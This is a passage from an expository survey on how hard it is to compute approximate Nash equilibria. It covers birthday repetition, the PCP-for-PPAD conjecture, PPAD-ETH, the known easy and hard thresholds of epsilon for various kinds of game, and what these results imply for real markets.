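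Now each of them chooses a block of √m players and an action for everyone in the block. There are at most 3m pairs of neighbours, and a given pair falls within two random blocks with probability 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Two blocks therefore contain about three pairs of neighbours on average, however large m is. Similarly, 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size.

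But the two-player game has many more actions. With m = 10,000, Alice has 100 blocks of 100 players and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose actions for each block, so she has about 1.3 × 10³² actions. Then log₂ n is about 107, and n^(log₂ n) is about 2¹¹³⁷². This is close to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the number of ways to choose an action for everyone on one side of the original game. Running a quasi-polynomial algorithm on the two-player game is therefore hardly faster than exhaustive search in the original game.

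Alice could still avoid blocks where her players do badly. To prevent this, the construction adds a second game, due to Ingo Althöfer, that punishes players who favour some blocks over others.

A harder problem is that Alice's payoff is an average over all her players. An ε-equilibrium of the two-player game limits how much those players could gain on average by changing strategy, but not how much each one could gain. If the average is at most 0.0001, at most 1% of the players could gain more than 0.01, but that 1% may be playing very badly. The polymatrix game therefore has to remain hard even when some of its players ignore their incentives.

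### When some players may fail

A weak (ε,δ)-equilibrium is a profile in which all but a fraction δ of the players can gain at most ε by changing strategy. With 1,000 players and δ = 0.01, ten players may play any strategy.

The hardness proofs for ordinary ε-equilibria can fail under this relaxation. In the Pure-Circuit example with 1,920 copies of a point, the copies take up more than 150,000 nodes, but only 80 nodes hold the point itself. If the gates that copy the result back into those 80 nodes are allowed to fail, we can extend any point to a solution by evaluating the other gates in order. Those 80 gates are less than 0.1% of the total, so even δ = 0.001 would make this circuit trivial to solve.

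For problems in NP, the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) solves the corresponding difficulty. The PCP theorem turns any formula into a set of constraints such that, if the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of them. In their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a similar result for PPAD, that for some constants ε, δ > 0, finding a weak (ε,δ)-equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even in polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

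Researchers usually state the conjecture for generalized circuits and derive the result for games from it. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a precise version of the conjecture: for some constants τ < 1/4 and γ < 1, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − γ of the gates, each with an error of at most τ.

The size of the circuit also matters. The original conjecture requires a quasilinear reduction, which turns End-of-Line circuits of size r into a circuit whose number of gates is r times some power of log r. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) notes that a reduction of this size already existed for the case where every gate has to work. If the reduction needed r² gates, Alice's blocks would contain about r players each, and the two-player game would have at least 2ʳ actions. A lower bound of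 2ʳ steps would then be useless, because reading the payoff table would take longer than that.

### Rubinstein's way around the conjecture

The conjecture was still open in 2016, so Rubinstein built a different polymatrix game in which a small fraction of the players can fail. It has only about √r players, but each has about 2^√r actions.

He started by changing the function whose fixed points mark the ends of paths. In his earlier construction, each step of a path changes one bit, so the function may move a point in only a few coordinates, and ignoring those coordinates would hide the movement. He replaced the corners of the cube with codewords of an error-correcting code. Any two codewords differ in a constant fraction of their bits, so each step now changes a constant fraction of the coordinates. It is then PPAD-hard to find a point that the function leaves nearly unchanged in most coordinates.

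PCPs for NP problems can reject a string that is not close to any codeword. This is not possible for PPAD problems, because they always have a solution. If a point is not close to any codeword, Rubinstein's function instead moves it in one default direction, so it is not a fixed point.

Alice's strategy represents a point x and Bob's a point y. Alice earns more the closer x is to y, and Bob earns more the closer y is to f(x), so both are satisfied only when x = y = f(x). But each payoff depends on one action from each player, and with 2^√r actions, an action can specify only about √r bits. Bob must therefore compute each coordinate of f(x) from about √r coordinates of x. This seems impossible with an error-correcting code, since a typical bit of a codeword depends on a constant fraction of the message bits.

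Rubinstein first rewrote End-of-Line so that each step along a path changes only a constant number of bits, and a counter shows which ones. He also used a linear code, in which the difference between two codewords encodes the difference between their messages. To find one bit of the next codeword, Bob encodes the few changes and combines the result with the same bit of the current codeword.

Only some strings are valid nodes in the rewritten problem, and checking a node normally means reading all of it. Each node therefore comes with a PCP of its validity, which Bob can check by reading a small random part. Unusually, each part of this PCP can be computed from only about √r bits of the encoded node. Because each check already reads about √r bits, Rubinstein gets an effect similar to that of birthday repetition without having to group players into blocks.

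### The conjecture becomes a theorem

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture with a quasilinear reduction. The preprint is *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on Lance Fortnow's website, lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

For two-player games at a constant ε, the theorem gives a second way to prove Rubinstein's result. The proof reduces End-of-Line to a sparse polymatrix game and then applies birthday repetition. It still needs PPAD-ETH, because birthday repetition produces a game with about 2^√r actions.

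The theorem does remove an assumption from results about other problems. In *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) study a market that assigns one good to each buyer, such as a room to each student. They proved, without assuming any conjecture, that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the number of buyers. For a constant error, they had to assume PCP-for-PPAD, because a constant fraction of the parts of their market may then fail.

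### When the slack shrinks

The sample size grows with 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the exponent in the running time by four. One might hope for an algorithm that depends less strongly on ε. Golowich (2026) shows in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that none is likely to exist. The theorem covers any slack that tends to zero slowly enough to stay well above 1/√n. It states that, for any c > 0, no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time

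n^(((log n)/ε²)^(1−c)).

Below about 1/√n, the sampling method is no longer competitive anyway, because trying every pair of supports is faster.

Ordinary birthday repetition gives a weaker bound. With blocks of k players, two blocks contain about k²/m pairs of neighbours, up to a constant factor. If this number is less than 1, the payoffs are multiplied by roughly the same number. They can therefore be smaller than the slack ε unless k is at least about √(εm). With the smallest such k, the number of actions n is about 2ᵏ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so m is about (log n)²/ε. A lower bound of 2ᵐ then becomes n^((log n)/ε), which has 1/ε in the exponent where the sampling algorithm has 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, the two exponents differ by a factor of 100.

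Golowich closed this gap by giving Alice and Bob blocks of different sizes. Alice has t blocks of h players and Bob has h blocks of t players, where t is much smaller than h and th is about m. Any two blocks then contain only a constant number of pairs of neighbours. Bob has 2ᵗ ways to choose actions for a block, which is manageable, but Alice would have 2ʰ, which is too many.

The construction therefore allows Alice only about 2ᵗ chosen combinations for each block. By mixing them, she can still represent every set of probabilities for the block, scaled down to about t/√m of its size. Further payoffs discourage her from leaving that scale. With m = 1,000,000 and t = 10, the payoffs shrink by a factor of about 100, whereas ordinary blocks of ten players would shrink them by a factor of about 10,000. Choosing t to be about ε√m makes m about (log n)²/ε², which gives the exponent of the sampling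 algorithm.

The AI model GPT-5.6-sol ultra generated the results in the paper, which is dated 10 September 2026. The theorem about equilibria assumed both PCP-for-PPAD and PPAD-ETH. OpenAI's preprint, dated two weeks later, proved PCP-for-PPAD, so the theorem now depends only on the assumption of PPAD-ETH.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), whose refutation OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In its exact form, ETH says that satisfiability with r variables and three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cr) steps for some constant c > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic solve the problem in time

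2^(O(r log log r/√(log r))).

The new algorithms do not speed up every NP problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into satisfiability creates too many variables.

The new algorithms do work on End-of-Line. PPAD-ETH states its bound in terms of the size of the problem's circuits, and a circuit with r gates becomes a formula with a number of variables proportional to r. Each gate gets one variable and a few clauses describing what it does. Further clauses require the input to be an end of a path other than the known start. The formula always has a satisfying assignment, and an algorithm can find one by fixing the variables one at a time and testing after each whether the formula is still satisfiable. The new algorithms therefore solve End-of-Line in time 2^(O(r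 log log r/√(log r))). If PPAD-ETH had assumed a lower bound of 2^(cr) steps, as ETH does, these algorithms would have disproved it.

PPAD-ETH allows the exponent to be smaller than r by a factor of any fixed power of log r. Deng and colleagues note that the original statement already allowed such reductions. The new algorithms divide the exponent by less than √(log r), so they are consistent with PPAD-ETH for c = 1/2. The table compares this reduction with larger ones for r = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors.

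| Running time for End-of-Line | The exponent is smaller than r by a factor of | Would it refute PPAD-ETH? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(r log log r/√(log r)) | about 3 | No |
| 2^(r/(log r)²) | 10⁶ | No |
| 2^(r^0.9) | about 10³⁰ | Yes |

To refute PPAD-ETH, an algorithm for End-of-Line would have to reduce the exponent by a factor that eventually exceeds every fixed power of log r. A running time of 2^(r^0.99) would be enough. An algorithm that finds ε-equilibria of two-player games in time n^((log n)^0.9) for every constant ε would also refute PPAD-ETH, because Rubinstein's reduction would turn it into a fast enough algorithm for End-of-Line.

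A large enough improvement in algorithms for satisfiability would also refute PPAD-ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They proved it equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability with three literals per clause in time 2^(r^(1−ε)). If this hypothesis is false, translating End-of-Line into a formula gives an algorithm for End-of-Line that is fast enough to refute PPAD-ETH. The converse may not hold, since a fast algorithm for End-of-Line might exploit the structure of paths and be no help with general formulas, so PPAD-ETH is a riskier assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

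Brunner and colleagues also show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Golowich's second theorem, which concerns free games, in which two cooperating players answer independently chosen questions, may be one of them. It assumes ETH itself, but its proof uses ETH only to exclude running times of the form 2^(m^(1−η)), and this kind of bound should still hold under the older hypothesis. Rubinstein's theorem needs no change, because its exponent of 1 − o(1) already absorbs logarithmic factors.

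Still, the refutation of ETH, which had been a standard assumption since 1999, is a reason to trust PPAD-ETH less. PPAD-ETH survived because it leaves more room for faster algorithms. The lower bounds for algorithms that only query the circuits still hold, but they don't cover methods like the new satisfiability algorithms, which work on the formula itself.

### Evidence that needs no assumption

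Some lower bounds need no unproved hypothesis, but they cover only certain kinds of algorithm. Pravesh Kothari and Ruta Mehta proved one for the sum-of-squares method in *Sum-of-Squares Meets Nash* (2018). This method replaces a system of polynomial equations with a semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program and can be solved efficiently. The program has a variable for every product of up to d of the original unknowns. A larger d gives a better approximation but a larger program, of size about nᵈ.

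In Kothari and Mehta's model, an algorithm learns about the game only from a solution of this program. It can then propose candidate strategies one at a time and find out whether each is an ε-equilibrium. They proved that, for a small enough constant ε, either the program or the list of candidates must have size at least n^(Ω(log n)), or n raised to at least a constant times log n.

The sampling algorithm fits this model, since it ignores the program and tries n^(O(log n)) candidates. The bound matches this number up to a constant factor in the exponent. The bound also applies to finding any equilibrium at all, whereas earlier bounds of this type applied only to finding one with a high payoff or some other special property. An algorithm that uses the payoff table in a different way could still be faster.

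Rubinstein's 2016 paper also proves, without any assumption, that an algorithm that learns the payoffs of an m-player game by querying them one at a time needs a number of queries exponential in m, even to find a weak equilibrium. Lower bounds on how much the players must communicate need no assumption either.

### Relative approximation

The quasi-polynomial algorithm exists because ε-equilibria measure gains on an absolute scale. Relative approximation measures them as a share of the payoff. When payoffs are positive, its well-supported form requires every action a player uses to earn at least 1 − ε times as much as the best response. Constantinos Daskalakis proved in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (2011) that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players and a constant ε, in games that may include negative payoffs. Rubinstein's theorem for polymatrix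 games has a similar corollary for two players.

In a two-player game that imitates a circuit with 10,000 gates, each gate gets about 1/10,000 of a player's probability, so its payoffs are around 0.0001. An absolute slack of 0.01 is a hundred times larger and lets the players ignore any single gate. A relative slack of 1% allows an error of only about 0.000001, and this error shrinks as the circuit grows. Constant relative slack can therefore be as strict as an inverse-polynomial absolute slack, if the game contains no larger payoffs that inflate the totals. The usual two-player constructions include such payoffs to make the players spread their probability evenly, so a hardness proof has to make these payoffs cancel.

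Sampling does not help here, because its error is absolute. For a game with 20,000 actions, the bound on s requires more than 10¹⁴ draws to get within 0.000001. The number of draws grows faster than the number of actions, so the running time is no longer quasi-polynomial. PPAD-completeness at a constant relative ε therefore does not imply a fast algorithm for the rest of PPAD.

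## How large can ε be before the problem becomes easy?

For several kinds of many-player game, researchers now know the exact ε at which finding an ε-equilibrium stops being hard. For two-player games, a wide gap remains between the values of ε known to be easy and those known to be hard. A polynomial-time algorithm achieves an ε of about 0.309, while the hardness theorem covers only some unspecified constant, which is probably tiny.

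| Problem | Hard for ε | Easy for ε | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized circuits | below 1/6 | 1/6 or more | PPAD is hard |
| Threshold games | below 1/6 | 1/6 or more | PPAD is hard |
| Two-action polymatrix games, well-supported | below 1/3 | 1/3 or more | PPAD is hard |
| Two-action polymatrix games, ordinary | below 0.088 | 1/3 or more | PPAD is hard |
| Two-action graphical games, well-supported | below 1 | only 1 | PPAD is hard |
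| Two-action graphical games, ordinary | below 1/2 | 1/2 or more | PPAD is hard |
| Two players, ordinary | up to some tiny constant | above 0.3092 | PPAD-ETH |
| Two players, well-supported | up to some tiny constant | 1/2 or more | PPAD-ETH |
| Three players, ordinary | up to some tiny constant | above 1/2 | PPAD-ETH |
| m players, m fixed, ordinary | any value below 1, if m is large enough | 1 − 1/m or more | PPAD-ETH |

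"Easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "PPAD is hard" means some problem in PPAD has no such algorithm. In the last four rows, running time is measured against the size of the full payoff table.

### Polymatrix games

Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium of a two-action polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3. They reduced directly from Pure-Circuit because going through generalized circuits would have given a threshold of only 0.05. The limit of 1/3 comes from the game that simulates a PURIFY gate. At ε = 1/3, an input probability of 1/2 would allow both of the gate's output players to mix.

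At ε = 1/3, a simple algorithm works. For each player, let D be the expected payoff from action one minus that from action zero. D lies between −1 and 1. In a polymatrix game each neighbour contributes separately to D, so it is easy to compute the highest and lowest values D can take. The algorithm has two steps:

1. If a player's D cannot fall below −1/3, fix that player on action one. If it cannot rise above 1/3, fix the player on action zero. Repeat, taking the fixed actions into account, until no other player qualifies.
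2. Let all remaining players flip a fair coin.

A fixed player's action is within 1/3 of the best response whatever the others do. For each remaining player, the lowest possible D is between −1 and −1/3, and the highest is between 1/3 and 1. When the remaining neighbours flip fair coins, D is halfway between its lowest and highest values, so it is between −1/3 and 1/3, and both actions are within 1/3 of the best response. For example, a player whose D can range from −0.4 to 1 has D = 0.3.

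The boundary for ordinary ε-equilibria is less clear. In 2022, Deligkas and colleagues could prove hardness only for a slack below 0.088, while the best algorithm they knew of for two actions achieved 1/3. With more than two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves any slack above 1/2. For well-supported equilibria with more than two actions, Deligkas and colleagues knew of no algorithm that guarantees less than the trivial slack of 1.

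Their method also applies to relative approximation in two-player games, where every action a player uses must earn within a fraction ε of the best payoff. Finding such a well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every ε up to 1/57, or about 1.8%, even when no payoff is negative.

### Graphical games

In a graphical game, a player's payoff can depend on several neighbours jointly, so the coin-flipping algorithm no longer works. Suppose a player with ten neighbours earns 1 for choosing one when all ten neighbours choose one, and 1 for choosing zero when they don't. The expected payoff from one minus that from zero can be anything from −1 to 1, but it is about −0.998 when the neighbours flip coins, because zero is then the right choice with probability 1023/1024. Both actions are therefore allowed only if ε is at least about 0.998.

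Deng and colleagues report that, for two-action graphical games, finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. Since every profile is a 1-equilibrium, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the trivial guarantee unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

Ordinary ε-equilibria are easier to find because a player who flips a coin between the two actions earns the average of their payoffs. This average is at most half the payoff range below the better action's payoff, so if every player flips a coin, the result is always a 1/2-equilibrium. Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/2.

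### Threshold games

In a threshold game, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. At an ε-equilibrium, a player's number must be at most ε if their neighbours' numbers add up to more than 1/2 + ε, and at least 1 − ε if they add up to less than 1/2 − ε. Otherwise any number is allowed. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/6.

At ε = 1/6, we can give every player with two or more neighbours the number 1/6. Every number we assign is at least 1/6, so these neighbours' numbers add up to at least 1/3, which is 1/2 − ε, and the player never has to choose a high number. Players with no neighbours get 5/6. A player with one neighbour gets 5/6 if the neighbour has 1/6, and 1/6 if the neighbour has 5/6. Each remaining player has one neighbour, and going from neighbour to neighbour leads to a closed loop. These players can all get 1/2.

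### The boundary for generalized circuits

Generalized circuits have the same boundary, but it took longer to find. Pure-Circuit was used to prove hardness for ε below 0.1, while at ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial because setting every node to 1/2 satisfies every gate. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε < 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε ≥ 1/6.

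The hardness proof needed a PURIFY gate that tolerates larger errors. The construction uses the fact that, for any two numbers a and u, either a ≤ u or a ≥ u. A comparison computes a from the input u. If u is a clear 0 or 1, a is the opposite bit, and otherwise a can be anything. Further gates produce two outputs. The first must be 1 whenever a ≤ u, and the second must be 0 whenever a ≥ u, so at least one output is a clear bit for any u. If u is already a clear bit, both outputs copy it.

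These gates need to confirm that x ≤ y, where x and y are a and u in either order. They compute d = x − y, which is at most ε after gate error if x ≤ y, and compare d with y and with t, an approximation of 1 − x. Even with gate errors, x + t is at least 1 − 2ε, and since x ≤ y, so is y + t. If ε is below 1/6, then 1 − 2ε is greater than 4ε, so y or t must be greater than 2ε. That number exceeds d by more than ε, so its comparison with d must output true. At ε = 1/6, y and t can both be 1/3 while d is 1/6. Both differences are then exactly ε, so both comparisons may output anything.

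For ε = 1/6, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's algorithm uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every node starts at 1/3, and the algorithm repeatedly goes through the gates and corrects their outputs. For example, an addition gate outputs 1/2 if both inputs are at most 1/3, because their sum is then between 1/3 and 2/3. Otherwise the sum, capped at 1, is at least 2/3, and the gate outputs 5/6.

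Such a process could cycle, since the output of a subtraction gate may have to fall and later rise. If both inputs are 1/3, the output drops to 1/6. If the first input then rises to 5/6, the output rises to 1/3, and if the second input then falls to 1/6, the output rises to 1/2. The algorithm therefore gives each node one of seven labels, some of which share a value, and its rules let labels change in only one direction. No node's label can change more than three times. A comparison gate fixes its output the first time its inputs force one. Later changes may remove the reason for that output, but they can never force the opposite one.

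A solution at ε = 1/6 may fail at a larger ε, where more inputs to the logic gates count as true or false. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore use a modified version of the algorithm for ε between 1/3 and 1/2.

They also found a limit on how many gates an assignment can violate before the problem becomes easy. For any constant ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy all but a 1/5 + ε fraction of the gates. It computes two assignments and keeps the better one. The first violates about a quarter of the two-input gates, chosen so that the rest of the circuit splits into parts small enough to solve by exhaustive search. The second violates at most as many gates as there are one-input gates. If four fifths of the gates have two inputs and one fifth have one, both assignments violate about a fifth of all gates. For any other proportions, one of them does better. The PCP theorem for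 PPAD, which says that the problem stays hard even if some constant fraction of gates can be violated, therefore cannot hold for a fraction above 1/5 unless PPAD is easy.

### Two players: from 1/2 to 0.309

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou found a very simple algorithm for a 1/2-equilibrium of any two-player game:

1. Choose any action i for player 1.
2. Let j be player 2's best response to i.
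3. Let k be player 1's best response to j.
4. Player 1 plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 always plays j.

Player 1 loses nothing when playing k, and at most 1 when playing i, so the average loss is at most 1/2. Player 2's action j is the best response to i and at most 1 worse than the best response to k, so player 2 can also gain at most 1/2 by switching.

The bound is tight for this algorithm. Suppose player 1 earns 1 if two coins match and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. If i is Heads, then j is Tails and k is Tails. Player 1 plays Heads half the time against an opponent who always plays Tails, earning 1/2 instead of 1.

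An algorithm that gives each player only a few actions cannot guarantee an ε below 1/2. Deng and colleagues recall an argument for this by Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi. It uses games where one player earns 1 and the other 0, and where every small set of actions has a reply that beats all of them. The two expected payoffs add up to 1, so some player earns at most 1/2. If the opponent uses only a few actions, that player could earn 1 by switching to the reply that beats them, a gain of at least 1/2.

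Later algorithms use linear programming to find strategies with more actions. They lowered ε to 0.382 and then 0.364, and in 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393. Their method tries to minimise the larger of the two players' possible gains. At each step, it solves a linear program to find a small change in both strategies that lowers this gain. The process stops when no small change helps, which can happen while one player still has a lot to gain. But the linear program also produces a second strategy for each player, and mixing the old and new strategies in the right proportions gives the 0.3393 guarantee.

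The record stood for about fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, lowered ε to any value above 1/3. They used the same descent but mixed in new strategies for the cases that had limited the earlier guarantee. Both algorithms do no better than their guarantees on some games, so improving either guarantee requires a different algorithm, not just a better analysis.

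Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached about 0.30954. After the descent, their algorithm takes one player's second strategy and uses a linear program to find the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two players' possible gains. The program again supplies a new strategy, and the algorithm repeats the step once from there. Doing this for both players gives four candidate profiles. A fifth is the best mixture of the strategies from the descent, and the algorithm outputs the best of the five. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

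Davit Gondauri had already reported a guarantee only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) lists about 0.30919 as the best two-player guarantee.

Progress on well-supported equilibria was slower. The first guarantee was 2/3, and two improvements brought it only to 0.6528. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) then lowered it to 1/2.

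### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, both players have the same actions, and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of such a game for any ε above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929. The algorithm only has to solve zero-sum games, which can be done with linear programming.

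The first step of the algorithm already gives ε = 1/3. Let A(i, j) be the payoff from action i against action j, and A(x, y) the expected payoff from mixed strategy x against y. Consider a zero-sum game in which one side chooses two actions i and j, the other chooses k, and the first side earns A(i, k) − A(k, j) from the second. Let v be the game's value, the amount the first side can guarantee on average.

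If v is at most 1/3, let x be the second side's optimal strategy. The best response to x then earns at most 1/3 more than x earns against its worst opponent. Since x earns at least as much against itself as against its worst opponent, both players using x is a 1/3-equilibrium.

If v is greater than 1/3, let a and b be the mixed strategies from which the first side draws i and j at its optimum. For every k,

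A(a, k) − A(k, b) ≥ v.

Averaging over k drawn from a gives A(a, a) ≥ A(a, b) + v, and averaging over k drawn from b gives A(a, b) ≥ A(b, b) + v. So A(a, a) is at least 2v, which is more than 2/3. No action earns more than 1, so both players using a is a 1/3-equilibrium.

To get ε below 1/3, Jaillet and Farina use the fact that the strategy a also earns at least v against every action. They repeatedly mix in a little of another strategy that makes the best responses less profitable, without losing too much of this guarantee. One such step gives ε = 0.323, and thirteen give exactly 0.3.

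### Adding players one at a time

We can extend any algorithm for finding approximate equilibria from r players to r + 1. Suppose the algorithm finds an α-equilibrium for r players. We fix any action s for the new player and find an α-equilibrium of the game among the others. The new player then plays s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and otherwise plays b, a best response to that equilibrium.

The new player loses at most 1 when playing s and nothing when playing b, so the average loss is at most θ. The others can gain at most α when the new player plays s and at most 1 when the new player plays b, for an average of

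θα + (1 − θ) = θ.

With one player, a best response is an exact equilibrium, so α = 0. Adding a second player gives 1/2, by the same steps as the simple two-player algorithm with the roles reversed. A third player gives 2/3, a fourth gives 3/4, and in general m players give 1 − 1/m.

A better starting guarantee helps little when an algorithm is extended to many players, because each added player increases 1/(1 − α) by 1, where α is the guaranteed ε. The two-player guarantee of 1/3 becomes 0.6 for three players. LegoNE, a system that combines a language model with automated analysis, found a three-player algorithm for any ε above 1/2. Extending that algorithm to ten players gives about 0.889, compared with 0.9 from the basic method.

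Tang and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by treating all the players together. Their algorithm makes small changes that reduce the largest possible gain, and makes a larger repair when no small change helps. It records how much earlier repairs relied on each player, so that later repairs can rely more on the others. For any constant σ below about 1.5867, it guarantees a slack of 1 − σ/m when the number of players m is large enough. If a thousand players are enough, the guarantee is about 0.9984 instead of 0.999.

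### Hard at every ε below 1

All these guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this is unavoidable if PPAD-ETH holds. Under that assumption, for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium.

They start from a two-player game G in which finding a δ-equilibrium is hard for some tiny δ, and build a game H with C players. Each player of H submits a list of t pairs of actions, where each pair contains one action for each player of G. The payoffs then depend on t rounds of filtering. All lists start with the same weight, and each round works as follows:

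1. Take the pair that each list contains for this round. Weighted by the lists' current weights, these pairs define a mixed strategy for each player of G.
2. Score every pair by the average of what its two actions would earn in G against these mixed strategies.
3. Reduce the weights of the lists with the lowest-scoring pairs until the total weight has fallen to a fixed fraction q of what it was.

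A player of H earns 1 if their list still has its full original weight after the last round, and 0 otherwise. After t rounds, only a fraction qᵗ of the total weight is left. Players who earn 1 have lost none of their weight, so they make up at most a fraction qᵗ of all players, and the average payoff is at most qᵗ whatever strategies the players use.

Suppose that none of the t rounds produces a δ-equilibrium of G. Then in every round, a substantial part of the weight must be on pairs that score well below the best possible pair. Deng and colleagues choose q so that the filter removes less weight than this. The filter can therefore take all the weight it removes from low-scoring lists, so a list with the best possible pair in every round would keep its full weight. Any player who switched to that list would earn almost 1.

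The payoff is only almost 1 because the player has to choose a list before the others' random choices are known. With many players, those choices are usually close to their average, and the expected loss is at most K/√C, where K doesn't depend on the number of actions in G. On average, players can therefore gain at least

1 − qᵗ − K/√C

by switching. If t and C are large enough, this exceeds ε, so the profile is not an ε-equilibrium. Every ε-equilibrium of H must therefore produce a δ-equilibrium of G in some round, and repeating the filtering calculation with the players' average strategy finds it.

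The required number of players is fixed but enormous. With ε = 0.9, q = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, which is far larger than the constant in Rubinstein's theorem, the proof needs 299 rounds to bring the average payoff below 0.05. The first round's contribution to K alone requires more than 10¹⁴ players. Ten players are too few for hardness at ε = 0.9, because the 1 − 1/m algorithm covers that case, but the true minimum could be anywhere between ten and the number the proof requires.

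The argument uses only the average gain, so it still works if most players ignore their incentives. With enough players, it is also hard to find a profile in which at least 1% of them, or any other fixed positive fraction, are within ε of their best response.

The construction requires no unproved assumption. It shows that if polynomial-time algorithms exist for every fixed number of players at even one ε below 1, such as 0.999, then they exist for every ε above 0. Only the last step, ruling out such algorithms with Rubinstein's two-player theorem, requires PPAD-ETH.

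If PPAD-ETH holds, the result also contradicts a conjecture about graphical games. The researchers who found the 1/2 boundary for two actions had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could find a 1/2-equilibrium with any number of actions. Deng and colleagues' games are hard at ε = 1/2, and they are graphical games because any game with a fixed number of players can be treated as one in which all players are neighbours.

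### The gap for two players

An algorithm that works for one ε also works for every larger one, so two-player games have a single boundary between hard and easy. If PPAD-ETH holds, this boundary lies between Rubinstein's constant and 0.30919. Deng and colleagues' method cannot narrow the range because it raises ε only by adding players. The explicit constants from Pure-Circuit don't apply to two-player games because they come from PPAD-hardness proofs for games with many players. A proof of that kind for two players would give quasi-polynomial algorithms for all of PPAD.

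There is also little reason to think that 0.309 is close to the boundary. It comes from the analysis of particular algorithms, and the previous record of 1/3 had also looked like a barrier. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds a 0.1-equilibrium in every two-player game, but nobody has shown that such an algorithm would contradict PPAD-ETH.

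## What does constant hardness say about real players and markets?

If PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithms, hardness at a constant ε implies that no realistic adjustment process quickly brings players near an equilibrium in every game, even if they ignore small gains. It doesn't show that players fail in any particular game, and equilibria are easy to find in some important kinds of game.

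### From slow computers to slow markets

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, quote Kamal Jain's summary of the argument: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." Players who keep adjusting their strategies are in effect computing something together, and a computer that knows all the payoffs can simulate each player in turn. If simple adjustment rules led players to an equilibrium of every game in a polynomial number of rounds, the simulation would be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. The same argument applies to a million traders thinking at once, because simulating them takes only about a million times as long as simulating one.

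The argument challenges the universality of Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein notes that much of the concept's appeal comes from Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. Hardness suggests that in some games an equilibrium exists but can't be found in practice. Economists can still use equilibria to predict behaviour in a particular game, but they need some reason to think its players can find one.

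A game can also have many equilibria, which may be a more serious problem for such predictions than hardness. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes two people who want to meet at an intersection in Manhattan. Every intersection is an equilibrium, so however easy the equilibria are to find, they don't predict where the two people will go.

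### Players who ignore small gains

In *What computer science can teach economics* (Hardesty, 2009), Constantinos Daskalakis suggests three responses to the hardness of exact equilibria: most games may be easy, another concept may describe markets better, or approximate equilibria may be easy to find and describe what people do. When he made these suggestions, the hardness theorems for two players covered only an ε that shrinks as the game grows, such as n⁻¹². No trader would change strategy for a gain that small, so a market could settle at an approximate equilibrium even if an exact one was too hard to find.

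In graphical games with two actions per player, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which no player can gain more than 0.49, almost half the payoff range, by changing strategy. So even players who would accept losses that large can't count on settling quickly in every such game. The PCP theorem for PPAD shows that the problem stays hard even if some small constant fraction of the players can behave arbitrarily.

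Two players might still find an approximate equilibrium that satisfies them, because the constant ε in the hardness theorem for two-player games may be too small for any player to care about.

### Are the hard games typical?

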